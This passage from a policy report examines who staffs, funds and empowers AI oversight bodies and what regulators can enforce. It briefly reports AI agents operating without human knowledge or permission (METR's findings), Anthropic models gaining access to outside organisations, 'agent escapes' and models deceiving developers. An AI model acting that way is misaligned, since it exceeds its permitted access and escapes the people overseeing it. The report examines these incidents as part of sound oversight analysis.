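Byline Times, a British news outlet, made a stronger accusation that September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", a word that covers many situations. A scientist whose institute once took a grant from an investor in Anthropic would have a conflict worth declaring, but a milder one than a scientist on Anthropic's payroll. Neither conflict would prove that anyone had changed the report. Itemised declarations of the kind the Umeå researchers asked for would let readers tell such cases apart.

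The UN also convenes the AI for Good Global Commission, a very different group from its scientific panel. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists nine people, six of them from companies, including Anthropic's Jack Clark, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Brad Smith. The commission's job is to promote infrastructure and useful applications as well as trust and safety, so it is not an oversight body. Its membership is a poor guide to how many seats the industry has on the scientific panel.

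| Body | People counted | From companies | What they can do, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security board (2024) | 22 | 13 | Advise a cabinet secretary |
| JTC 21 (2025) | 143 | About 79, including consultants | Draft standards on which national bodies vote |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | 40 | At least 2 | Write reports without proposing policy |
| AI for Good Global Commission (2026) | 9 named in early reports | 6 | Promote AI projects and trust in AI |
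| Frontier Model Forum board | One seat per member company | All | Run the Forum |

Of these, JTC 21's drafts come closest to having the force of law, and its members' names are among the hardest to find.

### Where testers come from and where they go

Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them learned to do it at a developer. UK AISI advertises the experience its staff gained at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both companies. Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer until September 2026, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano also worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US institute that is now CAISI.

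People also move in the other direction. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Later that year Rishi Sunak, who had set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, though he said he would give the pay to charity. Leung, by contrast, stepped back for personal reasons and became the British institute's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

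These careers show that the revolving door exists, but not how common it is. Well-known people are the easiest to trace and may not be typical of the engineers who run the tests. An institute that refused to hire anyone from a developer would struggle to do its job. But hiring from developers may bring the kind of influence Kwak described, in which officials come to share the views of people they know.

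Staff at both institutes must protect confidential information. British civil servants may not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave, and the Official Secrets Act makes some disclosures a crime. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' confidential information without legal authority. Developers would probably share much less without these rules, since a tester who has examined Google's unreleased model could be working for OpenAI a year later. But they also make it harder for a tester to tell the public that her institute has ignored a serious finding.

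Neither Britain nor the United States has a blanket ban on testers joining a developer. Senior British civil servants need approval for some new jobs for up to two years after leaving government. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, but generally lets them advise that company behind the scenes.

### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

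An official who hopes for a better-paid job could go easy on a future employer, or work harder to show how good she is. Research on other agencies has found both effects.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom go on to work for law firms that file patent applications. They linked examiners' decisions to their later careers, so they could compare how an examiner treated the firm that later hired her with how she treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that firm. These comparisons help account for examiners who are lenient with everyone and firms that file better applications.

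Patent examiners granted roughly 10 to 20% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient with firms that might have hired them but didn't, which is hard to explain by friendship with one particular firm. Later inventors cited the patents granted through this leniency less often, a sign that the patent office was approving weaker inventions. Tabakovic and Wollmann considered the results suggestive of capture, although they could have arisen without any examiner making a deal with a firm.

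*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found a mostly opposite pattern. It traced the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough each case was by the share of investors' losses that the agency recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the agency charged the chief executive.

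Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been associated with tougher enforcement. The study attributed this to lawyers building and displaying their skills, though it also found some signs of favour-seeking among those based in Washington. It can't fully separate ambition from ability, because the best lawyers may win more and get more job offers even if the prospect of a job never changed how hard they worked.

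The difference between the two studies' findings can be explained by what the future employer gains. A law firm that files patents benefits when an examiner approves its applications, and it has little reason to admire her for rejecting them. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the agency wins cases. It may also get more business when the agency is tough, because frightened companies need lawyers. Other employers can judge an SEC lawyer by the public results of her cases, whereas hardly anyone notices most of an examiner's many decisions.

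AI testers are somewhere in between. Developers employ people to find flaws in their models, so a tester who discovers a serious one shows potential employers her skill. But the developer whose model she tests may also hire her, as with patent examiners, and it could lose a great deal if she pushes to publish the flaw before a release. She might therefore look for problems very thoroughly but be rather accommodating about reporting them. Nobody has measured this. If it is right, it would help to let someone with no plans to work for a developer decide what the institute publishes. A long ban on joining developers would be cruder and might deter the people the institutes need.

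### Who brings evidence to regulators

People without a seat or a job at an agency can still write to it. American agencies usually have to invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them before deciding. Some researchers fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this happens in AI policy by examining the sources commenters cite.

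The researchers collected 40 proposed regulations and requests for information from ten federal agencies. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 were left after the researchers removed very short comments, mass campaigns and some other material. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group. The researchers used AI models to extract and help classify the citations, and checked samples by hand.

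In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies make assertions and their associations supply the legal argument.

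Comparing comments of equal length leaves out one advantage of rich organisations, which can afford to write longer ones. The researchers estimate that doubling a comment's length goes with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business could match the citations of a typical university comment by writing one twice as long.

About half of the business comments cited the business's own work, but there was no reliable difference between types of commenter. Businesses had been expected to cite themselves more than others did, as studies of public health comments had found. Just 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and they comprised 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the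 business figure rests on only 117 citations.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. Their results fit a milder version of the public-interest account, since people outside the industry do supply regulators with evidence when given the chance. But the evidence cited in comments isn't necessarily good, and the study doesn't measure what officials did with it. Other research they discuss found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, and that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments come with no change to the binding text. A company that has already made its case in private meetings may see little need to cite much evidence in a public comment.

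The US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 were less open, because senators chose the witnesses. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but 21 people testified, so the industry share was between 48% and 63%. The count also depends on how witnesses are classified. Leach lists Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, while the UN presents him as an independent scientist. Before he testified, he had signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful models, which few people in the industry wanted. Counting him as an industry voice would therefore misrepresent his opinion, even though it would be partly right about his affiliation.

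### Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust

A developer can put outsiders on its own board. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. The number of directors they elect was designed to grow to a majority of the board. They chose Jay Kreps, who co-founded the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, in 2025.

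Unlike an outside tester, a board majority can see confidential plans, reject a strategy and replace the chief executive, and no government has to pass a law first. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated public mission against shareholders' profits. If the trust's directors are willing to use these powers, they could delay a dangerous model more quickly than any existing testing institute could.

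The public has no say in who the trustees are. Anthropic picked the first ones, and the trustees now choose their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so investors have a way out if the trust harms their interests too much. Both Kreps and Hastings made their careers running technology companies, so a director who is independent of Anthropic's investors isn't necessarily an outsider to the industry.

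The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust come from the same small professional community as the people who test AI models. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, which would later test Anthropic's models.

The trust also cannot hold back competitors, so on the coordination account, even directors who cared only about safety might approve a release they would have postponed if every developer had to wait.

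## Who pays for oversight

Directors who want to postpone a release need evidence that the model is dangerous, and somebody has to pay for the tests that produce it. If taxpayers fund the tests, ministers and legislators can cut the tester's budget or dismiss its head. If the government instead charges every developer a compulsory fee, no single company can withhold its share, though the companies together may bargain over what they get in return. A developer that pays an auditor of its choice can hire a different one next time. Philanthropists can also fund the tests, but they can stop when their priorities change.

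### What taxpayers spend

UK AISI has by far the larger budget of the two government testing institutes. It got £240 million in the government's 2025 spending settlement, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million but gave no timeframe. If the institute spent the new money over three years, its annual budget would rise to about £106 million.

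techUK, the technology industry's British trade association, had asked for the increase in UK AISI's funding, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls it "a welcome win". Capture theory wouldn't lead us to expect an industry to lobby for a better-funded watchdog, but the industry had little to lose by asking. UK AISI can't order companies to do anything, and taxpayers pay for tests that help companies find faults in their own models.

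CAISI has much less money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress note that NIST received $1.85 billion the previous year, of which $10 million was for CAISI. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's current funding slightly higher, at $11 million, and lists the Trump administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year as $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's total funding for laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. The slides justify CAISI's increase by citing "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors, and don't mention protecting the public.

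A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount.

The EU AI Office's funding is hard to compare with that of other oversight bodies because the Office is part of a European Commission department. The Commission's administrative budget pays the Office's staff, and wider EU programmes fund its projects. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety, which gives some idea of the size of the Office's testing work but not of its total cost.

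Developers spend far more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported research and development costs of $49.3 billion for 2024, or about $5.6 million an hour. The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which lists the £120 million as $161 million.

| Money for oversight | Amount | Time in which Alphabet spent as much on research in 2024 |
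|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 fiscal year | $10 million | Under 2 hours |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | 5 hours |
| UK AISI, annual budget | About $89 million | 16 hours |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate of its needs | $100 million | 18 hours |
| UK AISI, extra money of October 2026 | $161 million | 29 hours |

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Alphabet also does research on phones, search and self-driving cars, and testing a model costs much less than building one. But testers have to hire from the same small group of people as developers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Many of UK AISI's staff took a pay cut to join.

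Funding seems to affect what the institutes find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, though Mint's figures imply nearly nine times the funding. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't list, so these lists are only a rough measure of its work.

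### When the government is the payer

A tax-funded tester has to please the government instead of developers. In April 2026, according to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, though it might have pleased people who worry about oversight bodies hiring from the companies they test. In May the Commerce Department took a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

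Taxpayers funded CAISI throughout, and Congress hadn't cut its budget. The administration could silence CAISI without cutting its funding because it belongs to an executive department. UK AISI's multi-year funding settlement protects it from annual budget fights, but it is also part of a government department, so a minister who disliked its findings could change its instructions.

### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

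A compulsory fee could easily pay for better testing. If the leading developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise the $100 million that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. FINRA already depends on fees from brokers that it can fine or expel. Researchers have studied this kind of funding most closely in the regulation of new medicines.

American drug companies have paid fees for the review of their applications since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and in return agreed to decide most applications by fixed deadlines. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it can't take the application to a competing agency, so the fee gives it little influence over the reviewers. The industry as a whole has more influence, because the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years,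 and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's approvals had bunched up in the last weeks before its review deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines had about five and a half times the odds of later being withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They had about four times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

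FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they couldn't reproduce the safety results from the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the errors and stood by their main conclusion. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation, because reviewers take longest over the most doubtful drugs.

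Even if the original result is right, it shows that reviewers who were short of time may have missed things, not that they favoured the companies that paid them. The industry's money mattered because it came with deadlines, which Congress could also have set for an agency funded entirely by taxes. Patients also benefited from the deadlines, since the FDA approved useful drugs sooner.

AI developers would want a similar time limit if they had to pay for testing, because a month's delay can cost them more than the fee. Hassabis's plan already has one, with tests "up to 30 days before release". A law could avoid the FDA's problem by letting the tester extend the testing period when it finds something worrying, and by fixing the fee for longer than five years.

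### Auditors whom the polluter hires

Under California's new laws, a developer that wants an audit picks and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar system for industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative.

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required certain highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. When independent engineers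 measured pollution at the same places, they found that 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

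- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those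 plants risked the most from an accurate report.

We can't tell how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Perhaps auditors became honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, because someone might repeat their readings, or because they had a better-paid job to lose. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but this evidence is weaker because it didn't come from the random assignment. They think the parts depended on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable and rechecks alone might have achieved little.

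AI audits would be harder to recheck than Gujarat's pollution audits. Two engineers can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same instrument, but two honest teams can test a model differently and reach different conclusions. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Random assignment among three or four evaluators is still possible, and a state would need only a central fund and a rule that developers accept the evaluator they are given.

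### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue aims of their own, charges the developers it works for. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the organisation generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo refuses work in which payment depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

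An evaluator may still worry about its next contract, as auditors may under California's rules. FAR.AI, another research organisation, does more to address this by limiting its income from commercial developers to 10% of its annual revenue, as *We are committed to transparency* explains. If an evaluator's entire income came from equal fees from five developers, losing one would reduce that income by 20%. If those fees made up only 10% of its income, the most FAR.AI's limit allows, the loss would be 2%. However, other funders would then have to provide the remaining 90%.

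Apollo started with a philanthropic grant (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its work was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell software that monitors AI agents. The first customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so a developer could be buying Apollo's software while Apollo is evaluating its model. The published rules on grants and investments don't cover that case, though Apollo could write one that does. Apollo has also reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI and a prominent critic of it.

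### Free access and the price of good relations

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its income comes from many foundations and individuals, from UK AISI, and in small part from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. It used to accept some donations from developers' staff, under a rule that excluded senior decision-makers and kept employees' gifts below half of METR's funding (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). It has since tightened the rule and now declines any gift made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction (*Why donate?*).

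Developers still give METR what it describes as "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. This is worth a lot because running thousands of tests on a frontier model is expensive. The developer spends less than a customer would pay for the same use, because it bears only the cost of running the model. If it costs a company 40 cents to provide what customers buy for a dollar, it can give an evaluator $5 million worth of use for $2 million.

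Donors could replace those tokens by paying the public price, but they couldn't buy access to unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. All four companies took part voluntarily, and METR is unusually frank about what it conceded in return. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed the removal only if it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions.

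METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and some smaller judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, though a careful researcher might leave out such claims anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a bigger loss because customers and legislators would find them very useful.

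The companies had no right to approve METR's final report, which concluded that AI agents inside their own businesses could plausibly start operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission. So METR's dependence didn't keep it from reporting a serious problem, but it seems to have made METR less willing to say which company had the problem worst.

Governments also accept help from developers. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research programme run by UK AISI, and Microsoft also pledged support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The programme funds research on making AI behave as intended and is separate from the institute's testing budget. The British government is also founding a laboratory to detect biological threats, with £100 million of public money and up to £200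 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory won't oversee either company, but a government that has built it around their models may be slower to confront them.

### Money that the funder can't take back

A funder has power partly because it can stop paying. Meta gave up some of that power when it created the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Trustees use the money to pay the board's members and staff, and Meta can't take it back if it dislikes a decision.

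Suppose a developer put $300 million into such a trust for an overseer that spends $30 million a year. If the overseer embarrassed the developer after three years, it would still have $210 million, enough for another seven years. With annual grants, it might have nothing. But after nine years the trust would have only $30 million left, and the overseer would have to start thinking about whether the developer would give again. A trust therefore only delays the funder's influence, unless the original sum is large enough to support the overseer indefinitely.

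*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends irrevocable funding for bodies that would oversee AI companies. It also recommends that members have fixed terms and be removable only for good cause, because a company that couldn't withdraw its money might otherwise replace the members. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Oversight Board and so have an interest in its reputation, though they admit that it is far from perfect. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how many of the adopted recommendations were burdensome for Meta.

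An AI overseer would need access to models as well as money to pay its staff. The Oversight Board can read a disputed post once it has the case. Even with a hundred-year endowment, METR would have nothing to test if developers stopped giving it access. Developers would need to commit to providing access for as long as they commit money, as Nguyen and her colleagues proposed for standards bodies.

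### The payer's hold on the overseer

The payer's power to choose, dismiss or defund an overseer seems to matter more than where the money comes from. METR takes no money from developers but still makes allowances for them, because they can deny it access. CAISI is funded only by taxpayers, and the White House could remove its head within a week. The FDA gets much of its income from the companies it regulates, but none of them can replace it with a more lenient agency, and the best-known complaint about its fees concerns a deadline that the whole industry negotiated. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who fears human extinction from AI, argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies, and names Apollo, METR and UK AISI as the leading evaluators. These three have different main sources of funding, so if the essay is right, the source of the money can't be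 the main reason evaluations help AI companies.

None of this proves the point, because no study has changed who pays an overseer while leaving the payer's other powers alone. The Gujarat experiment comes closest, but it removed the plants' power to choose their auditors and their power to pay them at the same time. The source of funding also affects how much money is available. A foundation or a small government budget can keep an evaluator independent of developers but may not cover the staff it needs, while developers could easily pay the full cost.

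On this evidence, a compulsory levy on developers looks better than voluntary payments, provided that someone else assigns the evaluators and developers can't negotiate how quickly or thoroughly the evaluators work. The levy would raise enough money without giving any one company leverage over its evaluator. SAFA's founders haven't said how they will fund it, but whether they can withdraw funding will matter more than whether they provide it.

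## What the bodies can enforce and what they have enforced

An overseer with secure funding still needs some way to make developers act on what it finds. The EU has used only the mildest of its large powers, while UK AISI has found weaknesses in models despite having no legal powers. The table therefore separates what each regime allows from what has happened under it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | UK AISI and CAISI | White House Accord |
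|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, to the state's emergency office | Yes, to the state, within 72 hours | None | Only to the company's own board |
| Right to inspect | Yes, including the model's inner workings | Companies file documents | Companies file documents | Only with the developer's consent | Only for an auditor the company hires |
| Power to block release | Yes | No | No | No | No |
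| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None | None |
| Right of appeal | To the EU's Court of Justice | Penalties need a court's approval | Penalties need a court's approval | No orders to appeal against | No orders to appeal against |
| Record by early December 2026 | Requests for information | First official summaries due from January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Tests and some published findings | Deadlines set for December and January |

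### How far the European Commission can go

The AI Office can inspect a developer much more closely than the American bodies can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Office's procedure. The Commission, to which the Office belongs, can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have.

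It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Those logs could reveal the test questions to the developer, which is the danger Hassabis saw in his own plan.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo's paid work for developers would therefore count against it but wouldn't automatically disqualify it.

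Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, gives misleading answers, or refuses access to a model. Under *Article 93*, it can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act, so it can't block a model merely because the model is dangerous.

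Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the developer what it has found and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If fined, the developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The €15 million alternative is relevant to concerns about entry barriers because, in principle, it exposes small companies to proportionally heavier fines than Google. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for a company with a turnover above €500 million, but a company with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum of €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company would probably pay much less than that.

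### What a 3% fine deters

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €60 billion can be fined at most €1.8 billion. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of paying that fine, the expected cost of breaking the rule is €180 million. A company that cared only about money would obey the rule unless it stood to gain more than that by breaking it.

The 10% is the chance that the Commission notices the violation, proves it, decides to fine the company, and wins in court. If it then imposed only a third of the maximum, the fine would deter only gains below €60 million. But if better inspection raised the chance of the full fine to 50%, the fine would deter gains of up to €900 million without any change in the law.

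Withdrawal from the market could be a bigger threat than the fine. If the same company earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, it would lose €3.75 billion in revenue from three months without European sales. But a withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, so the Commission would find it harder to carry out. Companies know this and may take the threat less seriously.

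The calculation leaves out reputation and the wish of many people at these companies not to cause harm. It describes the company a regulator has most reason to worry about.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In the year between, it held informal talks with developers about how they were complying. In a note on the change, the Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

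The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so Mätzler's date seems more likely. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before the requests as "very cooperative".

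One set of questions covered security, outside testing, and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training material nor joined the informal talks.

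The Office then turned to that summer's attack on Hugging Face and to incidents in which Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

Accounts differ on when it did so. Euronews published its report in mid-October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. There may have been two rounds of questions. She said that the companies had answered the August questions and reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of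 some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted to know how the two companies had since changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

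A case could fail on legal grounds because the Act exempts some research, and both companies were testing models when the incidents happened. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess the risks of internal research. The companies' lawyers may have another argument, because both incidents were disclosed before 2 August, when the power to impose fines began.

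### American state laws

California's SB 53, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at frontier developers. It requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework and reports on their models. According to Latham & Watkins, they must also provide the state with summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

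Under the law, a large developer can be penalised for failing to follow the safety framework it wrote or for failing to report an incident (Morrison Foerster, 2025). This gives the frameworks some legal force, which they lacked when they were voluntary, but it also gives developers a reason to make later versions vaguer.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only in court. The maximum of $1 million per violation is about what Alphabet spent on research every 11 minutes in 2024. If a company expects a 10% chance of having to pay it, the penalty deters only violations that would gain the company less than $100,000. Penalties can add up, so a company that hid 50 incidents would risk up to $50 million, but the penalty for a single decision about a single model is tiny. The law probably relies more on embarrassment and on employees. It protects staff who report serious dangers,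 and a developer that retaliates against them can be sued.

Outsiders cannot easily see how well this works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), though the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from January 2027, according to ZwillGen. A lawsuit against a developer would be public, but a decision not to sue might leave no public record.

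The definition of an incident also limits what developers must report to the state. As enacted, the category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under that category. Another category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that clearly increase catastrophic risk, but it is debatable whether the attack fits.

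New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Unlike those two states' laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, but these don't begin until 2028.

### Access that developers can refuse

UK AISI and CAISI have only the access that developers choose to give them. In Europe, voluntary access before August 2026 differed between companies. OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access to a new model. The Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had alarmed Hassabis, but The Decoder reported that those talks were moving more slowly than OpenAI's.

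Anthropic also declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that once the Commission's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

The Commission could wait for a date when it would be able to issue orders instead of requests, but UK AISI and CAISI have no such date. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before their release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that system as voluntary too.

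UK AISI has still found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through voluntary access. A company has the most reason to let the institute in when it expects help with problems it can fix, and the least when it expects a finding that would delay a release. The public hears about the tests that took place but seldom about those a developer refused, so we would learn more about the institute's position from a list of requests and refusals than from another list of successful tests.

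### The White House Accord in full

The six companies that signed the Accord sent senior people to do it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that they agreed to:

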